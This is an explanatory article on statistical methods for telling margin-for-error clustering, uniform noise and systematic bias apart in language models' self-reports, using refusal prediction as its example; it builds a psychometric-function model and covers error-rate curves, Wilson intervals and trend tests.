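# How to tell margin-for-error clustering from uniform noise and systematic bias in self-reports

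## What are the three kinds of error, and why tell them apart?

Researchers sometimes ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, about themselves. They may ask a model whether it knows an answer, whether something has disturbed its internal processing, or what it would do in a given situation. The model's reply is called a self-report. Self-reports are often wrong, and the errors may cluster around the hard cases, occur equally often in all cases, or lean towards one answer.

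A researcher can test a model's self-reports by asking whether it will refuse a request, yes or no, then making the same request in a fresh conversation and seeing whether it does. Gondil (2026), in *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?*, ran this test with 300 requests and four models. A model responds the same way every time to a clear request, such as a question about how vaccines work, which it answers, or a request for help building a bomb, which it declines, but it refuses a borderline request on some occasions and complies on others.

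The true label is the correct answer against which the researcher scores the self-report. Borderline requests need a convention for setting this label, and a natural one is to give the model the same request many times and set the label to "yes" if it refuses more than half the time. The boundary is then a refusal rate of one half. The signed distance, x, is how far a request lies from the boundary, calculated here as the refusal rate minus one half. It is positive where the correct report is yes and negative where it is no. A request that the model refuses 19 times in 20 has x = +0.45, one that it refuses twice in 20 has x = −0.40, and one that it refuses 11 times in 20 has x = +0.05, which is very close to the boundary. Scoring against a single response is more complicated because that response is itself partly a matter of chance. Other experiments might use a different scale for x, such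 as the strength of some signal inside the model.

Errors in self-reports matter because people already rely on them. According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), assessments in model cards, the documents that developers publish alongside a model, rest mainly on self-reports. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists accuracy as the first requirement for introspection and adds that self-reports often fail it. Based on experiments with numerical ratings, *Don't Ask* (2026) argues that nobody should use a self-report to measure an internal state without first showing that it tracks the state as it was before the question.

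### The margin-for-error principle

The theory of knowledge gives one reason to expect errors near a boundary. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that when our ability to tell cases apart is limited, we know that a condition holds only if it also holds in all sufficiently similar cases. This is the margin-for-error principle. Égré (2006), in *Reliability, Margin for Error and Self-Knowledge*, writes it as Kp → □p, where K means "one knows that" and □ means "in every case close enough to the actual one".

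Égré uses the example of baldness. Suppose the cut-off is 50,000 hairs and an observer cannot see a difference of 1,000 hairs or fewer. A man with 49,500 hairs is bald, but the observer does not know it, because a man with 50,500 would look the same and is not bald. Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, uses an unmarked clock with a single hand, seen from a distance. If the viewer's margin is five minutes and the hand points to four o'clock, the viewer knows that the time is between 3:55 and 4:05, but no more exactly than that. The viewer therefore knows that it is past 3:50 but not that it is past 3:57, even though both are true. Williamson holds that the same limit applies to knowledge of one's own states, such as feeling cold, but other philosophers dispute this.

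The same applies to the model. If it refuses one request 55% of the time and another 45% of the time, and the process that produces its self-reports can't tell the two apart, it will tend to give the same answer for both, and one of those answers will be wrong. Far from the 50% boundary, the requests it confuses have the same true label, so confusing them doesn't make its answers wrong.

The principle, though, is about knowledge, not error rates. A reporter that happened to guess right on every borderline request would make no errors, but by the principle it still would not know the answers. To predict errors, we also have to assume that similar cases tend to draw similar reports. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, defends roughly this assumption for human beliefs and calls it empirical. It is empirical for language models too. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) describes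 models' ability to monitor themselves as "limited in resolution", which fits the expectation, but coarse resolution overall does not show where the errors fall.

One can also expect errors near the boundary without accepting the principle, because a weak version of it is enough when combined with the assumption about similar reports. In *Some Thoughts on the Logic of Imprecise Observation*, Baltag and van Benthem accept the weak version, on which an observer cannot distinguish two close values by comparing them directly, but reject the strong version about knowledge. Their counterexample is a bathroom scale with a tolerance of 0.1 kg. If the true weight is 81.9 kg and the scale shows 82.0, the user can rule out 81.8, even though it is within 0.1 kg of the true weight.

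### Three patterns, three everyday cases

In margin-for-error clustering, errors become more frequent towards the boundary, on both sides, because the reporter cannot tell close cases apart. For example, a parent might read an old glass thermometer by eye to decide whether a child has a fever, which starts at 38.0 °C. The parent will judge correctly when the true temperature is 36.8 or 39.5, but will sometimes see a fever at 37.9 or miss one at 38.1. The spread of the noise, σ, is how far a reading typically strays from the true value.

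With uniform noise, errors occur at the same rate at every distance from the cutoff and on both sides of it. Suppose the parent has a good digital thermometer but is distracted by the television, and one time in ten writes down "fever" or "no fever" at random without looking at the reading. Half of these guesses are right by luck, so 5% of the entries are wrong, and the error rate is the same at 36.8 as at 37.9. A lapse is a single report that doesn't depend on the state it is about, like each of these guesses.

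Systematic bias is a lean towards one answer, and it comes in two forms that behave differently. One is a threshold shift, where reports switch from one answer to the other at the wrong point. Suppose an airline has a 23 kg limit and its airport scale reads 1 kg heavy, so reports switch from "within the limit" to "overweight" at 22 kg. The scale wrongly fails a 22.5 kg bag, but it still correctly passes a 15 kg bag and fails a 30 kg one. Every error is a false "overweight" for a bag between 22 and 23 kg. The symbol b is the signed distance from the limit to the point where reports actually switch, so b = −1 kg for this scale and b = 0 for an accurate one.

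The other form is blanket bias, in which the reporter wrongly gives one answer at a fixed rate whatever the distance. If the parent at the television always writes "no fever" when not looking, the parent records one feverish reading in ten as normal, however high the temperature, and never records a normal reading as a fever. λ is the rate of false "no" reports that do not depend on distance, and γ is the corresponding rate for false "yes" reports. The two rates are equal under uniform noise (both 5% for the parent who guesses at random) and differ under blanket bias (λ is 10% and γ is zero for the parent who always writes "no fever").

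Nothing stops one model from having all of these at once.

### Why an accuracy figure cannot separate them

In a hypothetical test, the model refuses half of 1,000 requests. Of the 1,000, 400 lie near the boundary and 600 far from it. Four invented reporters take the test. Each makes only one kind of error and gets exactly 100 reports wrong.

| Kind of error | Wrong, near, true label yes (of 200) | Wrong, near, true label no (of 200) | Wrong, far, true label yes (of 300) | Wrong, far, true label no (of 300) | Accuracy |
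|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-for-error clustering | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Uniform noise | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 90% |
| Threshold shift | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Blanket bias | 0 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 90% |

Accuracy is 90% in every row, so telling the four patterns apart requires splitting the errors by both distance from the boundary and true label. Distance alone doesn't separate clustering from a threshold shift, which both give 25% errors near the boundary and none far from it, or uniform noise from blanket bias, which both give 10% in each place. True label alone doesn't separate clustering from uniform noise, which both give 10% errors on each side.

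Accuracy also depends on which requests the researcher chooses. If the test includes 100 borderline requests instead of 400, with the total still at 1,000, the clustering reporter's accuracy rises from 90% to 97.5% even though the reporter hasn't changed. The uniform-noise reporter's accuracy stays at 90%.

Something like this happens with real models. In Gondil's test GPT-5.2 predicted its own behaviour correctly 88.9% of the time and Llama 3.1 405B only 80.0%, which makes it look as if GPT-5.2 has the better self-knowledge. Yet on d′, a measure of how well a reporter separates yes cases from no cases once one discounts any lean towards one answer, Llama scored 3.29 and GPT-5.2 scored 2.40. Llama's trouble was bias. It was right about 98.9% of the requests that it consistently refused and about 68.7% of those that it consistently answered, because it predicted refusal too often. (d′ has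 a blind spot of its own. It pools all distances, so the clustering and uniform-noise reporters in the table would get the same score.)

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) raises a related difficulty about experiments in which a researcher alters a model's internal activity and asks whether it noticed. If every altered trial is also unusual, high accuracy cannot show whether the model detects the alteration or only that something is odd. Sorting errors by distance and side does not settle which of the two the reports track.

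### What to do about each kind

If the errors cluster, it makes sense to believe the clear reports and distrust the borderline ones. For the clustering reporter in the table, this leaves 600 reports with no errors. If the reporter has uniform noise instead, it throws away 400 reports and the error rate among the rest is still 10%.

Asking again is the better remedy for uniform noise. If each report has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority answer of three reports is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five about 0.9%. These figures depend on the errors being independent. Eurachem's *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet for analytical chemists, warns that the familiar rule for averaging, that uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, holds only in some situations. A model that generates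 text deterministically will give the same wrong answer to the same question every time, so a researcher would have to vary the wording, and even then the errors may be correlated.

Repetition can help with clustering too, but slowly. If a request is so close to the boundary that 40% of reports are wrong, the majority of three reports is still wrong 35% of the time, and it takes about a hundred reports to bring that down to 2%. Baltag and van Benthem point out that combining enough imprecise observations can usually achieve any desired precision. That works only if the errors are independent, and a majority vote doesn't help when the request is exactly at the boundary.

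Repetition does not correct a threshold shift. The airport scale reads 1 kg heavy every time, so it needs recalibration. Weatherson observes in *Margins and Errors* that even a small error in a measuring device is a reason to adjust it, though the adjustment may not be worth making. For a model with a threshold shift, the researcher can ask for a rating instead of a yes or no and move the cut-off. Repetition does reduce the errors from blanket bias if the false answers come at random. When the parent who fails to look one time in ten checks the same fever three times, the majority entry is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If the same requests draw the false answer every time, asking again changes nothing. In either case, the researcher can give less weight to the answer that the model overuses. In the table, the reporter with blanket bias is right all 400 times it says "no" but only 500 of the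 600 times it says "yes".

The wrong remedy can lower accuracy. A common way to filter out doubtful reports is to keep only those the model gives with high confidence. When Gondil did this with Llama, accuracy fell from 80.0% to 76.3%.

### Some statistical vocabulary

The normal distribution is the bell curve, and Φ(z) is the probability that a random draw from it, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16 and Φ(−2) is about 0.02. If the noise in a reading is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, a case at distance x from the boundary lands on the wrong side with probability Φ(−|x|/σ). For the parent with the glass thermometer, if σ is 0.2 °C, the error rate is 31% at 38.1 °C, 16% at 38.2 °C and 2% at 38.4 °C.

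A null hypothesis is a claim of "no difference" that researchers try to reject with a statistical test, for example that the error rate is the same at every distance. They calculate how often data at least as uneven as theirs would turn up if the null hypothesis were true, and reject it if such data would be rare. Failing to reject it does not show that it is true, because there may have been too few reports to detect a difference.

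A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments, usually 95%. Ten errors in 100 reports give an interval of roughly 6% to 17% for the error rate, while 100 errors in 1,000 reports give roughly 8% to 12%.

The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis were true. Suppose a model makes three errors in ten reports. The probability of that is about 0.06 if the true error rate is 10% and about 0.27 if it is 30%, so the data favour 30% by a factor of between four and five. A likelihood differs from the probability that the hypothesis is true, which also depends on how plausible the hypothesis was before the data came in.

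## What pattern of errors does each kind produce?

A single formula can describe all four invented reporters, with different parameter values for each. It gives the probability that a reporter answers yes about a case at signed distance x from the boundary, and it takes three steps to build.

Suppose first that the reporter has an internal reading of x with a random error, which is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. A case at x = 1 might produce a reading of 0.3 on one occasion and 1.6 on another.

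The reporter then compares the reading with a threshold, b, and answers yes if the reading is higher. The probability of a yes is Φ((x − b)/σ). Its graph against x is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes one half at x = b.

The last step adds lapses, the reports that ignore the reading altogether. A share γ of all reports are lapses that come out as yes, and a share λ are lapses that come out as no. The remaining share, 1 − γ − λ, follows the S-shaped curve. Adding the two ways of getting a yes gives the reporting model:

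P(yes at x) = γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ((x − b)/σ)

The formula comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, where it is called the psychometric function. In *The psychometric function I*, Wichmann and Hill give a general form that allows other S-shaped curves in place of Φ. They consider γ and λ secondary because guesses and lapses reveal little about the perceptual mechanism. These two rates matter more for self-reports, because uniform noise and blanket bias can be described by γ and λ alone.

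Machine learning research on mislabeled training data uses an equation of the same form. In *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) use it to relate the probability of the recorded label to that of the true one, with a separate error rate for each class. They require the two rates to add up to less than 1. The same condition makes sense here, because at γ + λ = 1 every report is a lapse and the answers carry no information about x.

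### What each parameter does

σ controls how gradually the answers change from no to yes. With a very small σ the curve jumps at the threshold, and with a large one it rises slowly over a wide range of cases.

Variation between inputs can play the part in a language model that random noise plays in an animal's senses, even if the model always gives the same output for the same input. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) created this variation by asking models to judge many images with equally strong evidence for the right answer but different irrelevant details, such as the arrangement of the elements. For self-reports, the equivalent is a set of requests that the model refuses equally often but that differ in topic or wording, and σ is the spread of the readings across that set.

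The S shape doesn't depend on the bell curve either. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives it by assuming a penalty for responding very differently to neighbouring cases. If all cases are equally likely beforehand and the advantage of answering yes grows with x, the best trade-off between accuracy and this penalty is an S-shaped curve.

b moves the whole curve sideways and leaves its shape alone. Human vision has a well-known example, in which a vertical line looks longer than a horizontal line of the same length. In data discussed in *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011), people who compared two equal lines judged the vertical one to be longer 88% to 96% of the time.

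Something similar happens when language models decide whether to refuse. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. All 13 refused more readily under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed direct answers. The prompts had much less effect on d′, which measures how well the models told unsafe requests from safe ones. In the formula, the prompts mainly changed b and left σ roughly the same. The study tested refusals, but wording could plausibly shift the threshold for self-reports too.

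γ and λ squeeze the curve vertically, so that it runs from γ up to 1 − λ instead of from 0 to 1. If lapses come from inattention, then γ + λ is the share of reports made without attending, and the ratio of the two rates shows which way the guesses lean. For example, γ = 3% and λ = 9% would mean that the reporter ignores the state 12% of the time and guesses "no" on three-quarters of those occasions.

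Lapses can have other causes, though. Pisupati, Chartarifsky-Lynn and colleagues (2021), in *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration*, trained rats to judge whether clicks or flashes came at a high or a low rate. The rats' two lapse rates added up to 17% for flashes and 21% for clicks. When the researchers increased the reward for correct "high" choices, the rats made fewer errors on the highest rates but not on the lowest. Inattention should have changed both, because an inattentive rat does not know which kind of trial it is on. The researchers concluded that the rats sometimes tried the other option on purpose. A fitted λ or γ therefore measures how often distance-independent errors occur but does not identify their cause.

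### Error rates on each side of the boundary

Take a case at distance d from the boundary whose true label is yes, so that x = d. The reporter is wrong if it answers no, and the formula gives the probability of that as

λ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ(−(d − b)/σ)

For a case equally far away on the other side, x = −d and the wrong answer is yes. Its probability is

γ + (1 − γ − λ)Φ(−(d + b)/σ)

The two expressions differ only in the first term (λ or γ) and the sign of b. The two sides can therefore have different error rates only if the lapse rates are unequal (blanket bias) or b is non-zero (a threshold shift). As d grows, the Φ terms shrink to zero, so far from the boundary the error rate is close to λ on the yes side and γ on the no side.

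Errors can thus cluster near the boundary or be spread evenly, and they can be symmetric or one-sided, which makes four pure patterns. The table gives an example of each. Any parameter that a row doesn't list is zero, or negligibly small in the case of σ.

| Pattern | Parameters | Errors when the true label is yes, at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 | Errors when the true label is no, at distances 0.5, 1 and 2 |
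|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-for-error clustering (near, symmetric) | σ = 1 | 31%, 16%, 2% | 31%, 16%, 2% |
| Uniform noise (flat, symmetric) | γ = λ = 0.1 | 10%, 10%, 10% | 10%, 10%, 10% |
| Threshold shift (near, one-sided) | b = 1.5 | 100%, 100%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Blanket bias (flat, one-sided) | λ = 0.2 | 20%, 20%, 20% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

The uniform-noise reporter decides a fifth of its reports by coin flip and gets half of those wrong. The threshold-shift reporter answers yes only when the reading is above 1.5, so it misses every yes case at or below that value and gets everything else right.

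Error rates don't simply add when one reporter has several of these patterns. If the clustering reporter also flips a coin for a fifth of its reports, its error rates at the three distances become 35%, 23% and 12%. Adding the first two rows of the table would give 41%, 26% and 12%. The rates differ because some of the coin flips replace reports that would have been wrong anyway.

Research on mislabeled training data divides errors in much the same way. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) distinguishes symmetric noise, with a constant error rate, from class-conditional noise, where the rate depends only on the true label. These correspond to uniform noise and blanket bias. The paper also defines boundary-conditional noise, where errors are more common near the boundary. This definition allows a separate error function for each class, so it can describe both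 clustering and a threshold shift. In some such models, the error rate can approach one half near the boundary, according to *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026).

In the reporting model, clustering and uniform noise can't produce an error rate above 50%, separately or together. If b = 0 and γ = λ, the error rate is exactly 50% at the boundary and lower everywhere else. A true error rate above 50% on one side of the boundary therefore requires some kind of bias.

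Kumaran and colleagues found a clear example in Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. In a task comparing the sizes of two circles, the model was biased against answering "below". Its fitted curve implied that it would choose "below" only about 12.5% of the time when the evidence was evenly balanced. If "below" counts as yes, the model would be wrong about 87.5% of the time just on the yes side of the boundary and about 12.5% of the time just on the no side. With a normal curve, this corresponds to a threshold shift of about 1.15σ.

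### How merging the two sides hides bias

Researchers often plot errors near a boundary against absolute distance, |x|, which groups cases from both sides. This doubles the number of reports at each distance and makes the curve smoother. For example, in *Examining auditory modulations on detecting and pooling visual global motion*, people judged whether motion was to the left or right of vertical, and the researchers combined the left and right accuracies at each angle. The conventional analysis keeps the directions separate to estimate response bias as well as the threshold, but it did not suit the experiment's four sound conditions.

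Merging the two sides can make a biased reporter look unbiased. Consider a reporter with σ = 1 and b = 0.5, which makes it somewhat too reluctant to answer yes. At distance 0.5, it is wrong 50% of the time when the true label is yes and 16% of the time when it is no. With equal numbers of cases on each side, the merged error rate is 33%. An unbiased reporter with the same σ has an error rate of 31%, and a difference of two percentage points is too small to detect in most experiments.

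| Distance | True label yes (b = 0.5, σ = 1) | True label no (b = 0.5, σ = 1) | Both sides merged | Unbiased reporter, σ = 1 | Unbiased reporter, σ = 1.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% | 33% | 31% | 33% |
| 1 | 31% | 7% | 19% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 1% | 4% | 2% | 4% |

The last column shows that a slightly noisier reporter with no bias has the same merged error rates, to the nearest percentage point, as the biased one. The shift makes yes cases harder by b and no cases easier by b, so once the sides are merged it acts like an extra random error of plus or minus b. The combined spread is about √(σ² + b²), which is 1.12 here. Even with unlimited data, a researcher who looked only at absolute distance would tend to conclude that the biased reporter had no bias and 12% more noise than it has.

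A related problem occurs in psychophysics when people compare two stimuli and the order of presentation shifts their psychometric curve. *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* cites a warning from the psychologists Ulrich and Vorberg that fitting one curve to both orders can seriously distort the estimate of sensitivity.

The merged error rate right at the boundary doesn't help either. Two cases just on either side of it get a yes with almost the same probability, p. The report is wrong with probability 1 − p for the yes case and p for the no case, and these average one half. Qwen's 87.5% and 12.5% also average 50%, as an unbiased reporter's would. This holds for any values of b, γ and λ, as long as σ is not zero and the two sides contribute equally.

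Merging the error rates hides blanket bias even more completely. The reporter in the earlier table that misreports 20% of yes cases and makes no other errors has a merged error rate of 10% at every distance. Uniform noise in which coin flips decide a fifth of reports produces the same rates, so more data would not separate the two. The merged rate also depends on the mix of cases, and would be 15% if three-quarters of them had the true label yes.

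For *Similar contrast sensitivity functions measured using psychophysics and optokinetic nystagmus*, Dakin and Turnbull (2016) asked thirty people to report whether faint patterns were drifting left or right, while a camera recorded their reflexive eye movements. Someone who favours "right" scores better on rightward patterns and correspondingly worse on leftward ones, even when the patterns are too faint to see. They measured this bias by splitting the data by direction and fitting each half separately. In 31% of 150 comparisons, they found a significant bias in the reports, the eye movements or both.

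The same split can be applied to language models using the refusal predictions that Gondil collected. The table below converts his accuracy figures into error rates. A request is "clear" if the model refused it at most 20% or at least 80% of the time, and "leaning" if the model refused it 20–40% or 60–80% of the time. The merged figures give equal weight to the low-refusal and high-refusal ranges.

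| Model | Leaning, mostly answered | Leaning, mostly refused | Leaning, merged | Clear, answered | Clear, refused | Clear, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 34% | 31% | 32% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44% | 33% | 39% | 31% | 1% | 16% |

The merged columns make Llama look like a model with errors near the boundary plus a good deal of uniform noise. The split columns show its lean towards predicting refusal. For GPT-5.2, merging loses very little, because its errors are nearly symmetric. (Some of the rise near the boundary comes from the refusals themselves, which vary from one attempt to the next and so are hard for any reporter to predict.)

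Merging can also mislead when it combines different versions of a question. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, studied rats whose choices depended partly on earlier trials. Pooling trials with different biases produced a curve with apparent lapses, even though the individual choices still depended on the evidence.

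The same could happen to a researcher who pools several wordings of a self-report question. Suppose σ = 1 and nine wordings in ten have no bias, but the tenth has a threshold shift of b = 3. At distance 2, about 10% of yes cases are reported wrongly, compared with 2% for the unbiased wordings alone. If the experiment had no cases beyond distance 2, the extra errors would look like a blanket bias. The extra errors almost vanish by distance 5, because the evidence there is strong enough to overcome the shift.

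### What each pattern predicts

So absolute distance alone reduces the four patterns to two. The table lists what each pattern predicts when the sides are kept separate. The difference between sides is the error rate for true yes cases minus the rate for true no cases.

| Pattern | Slope with distance | Difference between sides | Error rate far from the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin-for-error clustering | Errors fall equally on both sides | None | Zero |
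| Uniform noise | Flat | None | The same on both sides (γ = λ) |
| Threshold shift | Errors fall, from a higher level on one side | Largest at the boundary, shrinking to zero | Zero |
| Blanket bias | Flat on each side, at different levels | λ − γ at every distance | λ for yes cases, γ for no cases |

The last column applies only if some cases are far from the boundary compared with σ and b, which a bounded scale may not allow. On the refusal-rate scale, no request can be further than 0.5 from the boundary. Llama's error rates of 31% and 1% on clear requests fit a blanket bias with γ = 0.31 and λ = 0.01, but they also fit a threshold shift of b = −0.29 with σ = 0.32 and no lapses, if the clear requests are ones the model refuses 5% and 95% of the time.

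Requests closer to the boundary should help distinguish these explanations. At refusal rates of 30% and 70%, the threshold shift predicts errors of about 61% and 6%, a gap of 55 percentage points, while the blanket bias predicts a gap of 30 points. The observed gap for leaning requests was 11 points, which fits neither explanation well. However, Llama had only 18 requests near the boundary.

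## How is an error-rate curve built and tested?

An error-rate curve plots the share of wrong reports against distance from the boundary, separately for true yes cases and true no cases. The order of the work matters because most of the choices that can spoil the curve are harmless only if the researcher makes them before looking at the errors. The researcher first sets the boundary and the distance measure, then chooses the bins, tallies the counts, computes the intervals and runs the tests.

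In an invented data set, a researcher asks a model once for each of 600 requests whether it will refuse, and separately gives it each request many times to measure how often it refuses. Plain refusal rates bunch cases far from 50% into a narrow range, so the researcher uses the log-odds of refusal, the natural logarithm of the ratio of refusals to compliances. A request that the model refuses half the time still has x = 0. Refusal rates of 62%, 82% and 97% become x = +0.5, +1.5 and +3.5, and rates of 38%, 18% and 3% become x = −0.5, −1.5 and −3.5.

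### What to fix beforehand

The distance must be measured independently of the self-reports it will help to score. If the researcher called a request "borderline" because the model gave mixed self-reports about it, errors would cluster there by construction. The log-odds scale also needs a rule for requests that the model refuses 20 times out of 20, because their log-odds are infinite. One option is to add half a refusal and half a compliance to each request's counts, which puts those requests at about 3.7.

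The researcher then divides each side into bins from 0 to 1, 1 to 2 and 2 to 5, with midpoints at 0.5, 1.5 and 3.5. Looking at the distances while choosing bins does no harm, for example to make sure each bin holds enough cases. Here each of the six bins holds 100 cases.

### Counting errors and attaching intervals

| Bin midpoint | Wrong reports | 95% Wilson interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
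| −3.5 | 2 of 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% |
| −1.5 | 8 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| −0.5 | 32 of 100 | 23.7% to 41.7% |
| +0.5 | 32 of 100 | 23.7% to 41.7% |
| +1.5 | 8 of 100 | 4.1% to 15.0% |
| +3.5 | 2 of 100 | 0.6% to 7.0% |

The usual textbook interval, the Wald interval, is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed error rate and n is the number of reports. For two errors in 100 reports, it runs from −0.7% to 4.7%, even though an error rate can't be negative. For no errors in 100, its width is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never errs.

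The Wilson interval avoids both problems. With k errors in n reports and z = 1.96, it is

(k + z²/2)/(n + z²) ± z√(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)/(n + z²)

Since z² is about 4, the centre of the interval is roughly the error rate after adding two wrong reports and two right ones. With no errors in 100 reports, the interval runs from 0% to 3.7%.

The difference matters most in small samples and at rates near 0% or 100%, which is where the far bins usually are. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated test results for models whose true accuracy was known. With 100 questions, the textbook "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and even less often in smaller tests. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals, as *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) did for small samples. Resampling the data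 many times (the bootstrap) is a popular alternative, but *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) warns against it for samples under 100. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics on fewer than 15 items, which would be a sensible minimum for a bin too.

All of this assumes that the reports are independent. Suppose each bin held ten requests with ten reports on each, and reports on the same request had a correlation of 0.3. A standard correction divides the number of reports by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 100 reports would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. The interval for a near bin would widen to 18%–51%. Even that is somewhat too narrow, because an accurate interval for grouped data also has to allow for the small number of groups, as *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language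 Models* (Anglin, 2026) shows.

Two bins can have different true error rates even when their intervals overlap. The middle and far intervals overlap, but with the two sides combined, the middle bin has 16 errors in 200 and the far bin has 4 in 200. If the true rates were equal, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 0.6% of the time, so the errors do keep falling beyond the middle bin.

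### Testing for a trend

A trend test asks whether the error rate goes up or down with distance, and the Cochran–Armitage test is a common one for counts like these. Each side has 42 errors in 300 reports, or 14%. If the curve were flat, the researcher would expect 14 errors in each bin. The observed counts differ from that by +18, −6 and −12. Multiplying each difference by its bin's distance and adding gives

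T = 0.5 × 18 + 1.5 × (−6) + 3.5 × (−12) = −42

If the curve were flat, T would average zero, with variance p(1 − p)[Σnd² − (Σnd)²/N], where p is the overall error rate on that side, n the number of reports in a bin, d the bin's distance and N the total number of reports on that side. The variance here is 56.2, so the standard deviation is 7.5 and T is 5.6 standard deviations below zero. A trend this strong would occur by chance about twice in 100 million tries. When the T values for the two sides are added together, and their variances are too, the combined T is 7.9 standard deviations below zero.

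The test has to use absolute distance within each side. If the researcher used the signed distances (−3.5 to +3.5) in a single test across all six bins, the two sides would cancel and T would be exactly zero.

The result rules out uniform noise and blanket bias as the whole explanation, since either would produce a curve that is flat on each side. It also rules out a threshold shift with negligible reporting noise, which would put all the errors on one side. It does not rule out mixtures, such as clustering plus some lapses or clustering plus a modest shift. Formally comparing the two sides is a separate test.

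A significant trend also doesn't show that errors fall at every step. *Tests of trend between disease outcomes and ordinal covariates* warns that popular trend tests may not test for this. If the middle and far bins swapped places, making the counts on each side 32, 2 and 8, the result would still be −4.0 standard deviations, even though the error rate quadruples between the last two bins. So the researcher should always check the counts too.

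### What the far bins show

The two far bins together have 4 errors in 200, a rate of 2% with an interval from 0.8% to 5.0%. Errors that don't depend on distance must appear in the far bins too, so they can account for at most about 5 of the 32 percentage points near the boundary, and probably fewer.

The lower limit is harder to interpret because its meaning depends on the shape of the reporting noise. If the noise follows a bell curve with σ = 1, which fits the near bins well, it should produce an error at distance 3.5 only about once in 4,000 reports. Four errors in 200 would then be extremely unlikely, which points to a lapse rate of about 2%. If the noise has fatter tails, so that large misreadings are more common, the error rate at that distance could be 1% without any lapses, and four or more errors in 200 reports would occur about one time in seven.

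A bin further out would settle whether the errors come from lapses or noise, because lapses would keep the error rate at 2%, while with most kinds of noise it would keep falling. More reports at the same distance would not settle this very well.

### Bins or a continuous curve?

Binning ignores the differences between cases in the same bin, and the boundaries can seem arbitrary when they put 1.9 and 2.1 in different groups. The alternative is to fit a curve to the individual reports.

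Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of an error change by a fixed amount for each unit of distance. Fitted to the example, with every case placed at its bin's midpoint, it gives a slope of −1.25 (95% interval −1.62 to −0.87), which means the odds of an error fall by a factor of about 3.5 per unit. The model summarizes the trend compactly and can easily include other variables, such as request length.

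The fitted curve has the wrong shape, though. It predicts error rates of 30%, 11% and 1% instead of 32%, 8% and 2%. At the boundary it gives 44%, but the merged error rate there should be 50%. At distance 6 it gives 0.05%, because a straight line in log-odds doesn't allow for lapses, so the curve is unreliable for estimating the error rate far from the boundary.

Splines are more flexible. They join several short curves smoothly at chosen distances, called knots, so they can fall steeply and then level off. This flexibility also lets them fit chance variation in the data, especially in the far region, where this example has only four errors. The researcher should fix the number and position of the knots in advance, as with the edges of bins.

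Isotonic regression assumes only that errors never increase with distance, and finds the best-fitting curve that meets this condition. In the example it returns the observed rates unchanged. If the counts on one side had been 32, 8 and 12, it would have averaged the last two and returned 32%, 10% and 10%. Because the method assumes that errors never increase, a falling curve isn't evidence that they fall. Given the counts 14, 9 and 17, which look like noise around a flat line, it still returns a curve that steps down from 14% to 13%.

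For most self-report experiments, it is probably best to report the counts in a table of signed bins and also fit a continuous curve to check that the conclusion doesn't depend on the bin boundaries.

### How bins can mislead

Bins that are too wide hide the shape of the curve. With a single bin on each side, the example shows only a 14% error rate, which uniform noise would also produce. Wide bins can also make an unbiased reporter look biased. Suppose one bin on each side covers everything from 0 to 2. On the yes side, 80% of cases lie around 0.5 and 20% around 1.5, and on the no side the proportions are reversed. The error rates would be 27% on the yes side and 13% on the no side, which looks like a lean towards "no" even though the reporter treats both sides alike.

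If bins are too narrow, each one has too few reports to estimate its error rate precisely. For example, two errors in ten reports give an interval from 6% to 51%.

Choosing bins after seeing the errors is worse, because it can produce a significant result when no cluster exists. Suppose the true curve is flat and a researcher tests ten separate zones for unusually frequent errors. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The researcher could then call the zone with the false alarm "near the boundary" and report a cluster. If there is no natural way to set the bins in advance, it is safer to choose them using half of the data and run the test on the other half.

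### When borderline cases differ in other ways

Careful binning doesn't help if cases near the boundary also differ from far ones in length, topic or difficulty. Suppose the model's errors depend only on request length, and it gets 42% of its reports wrong for long requests and 2% for short ones. If 75 of the 100 requests in each near bin are long, along with 15 in each middle bin and none in the far bins, the expected error counts are 32, 8 and 2, the same as in the example.

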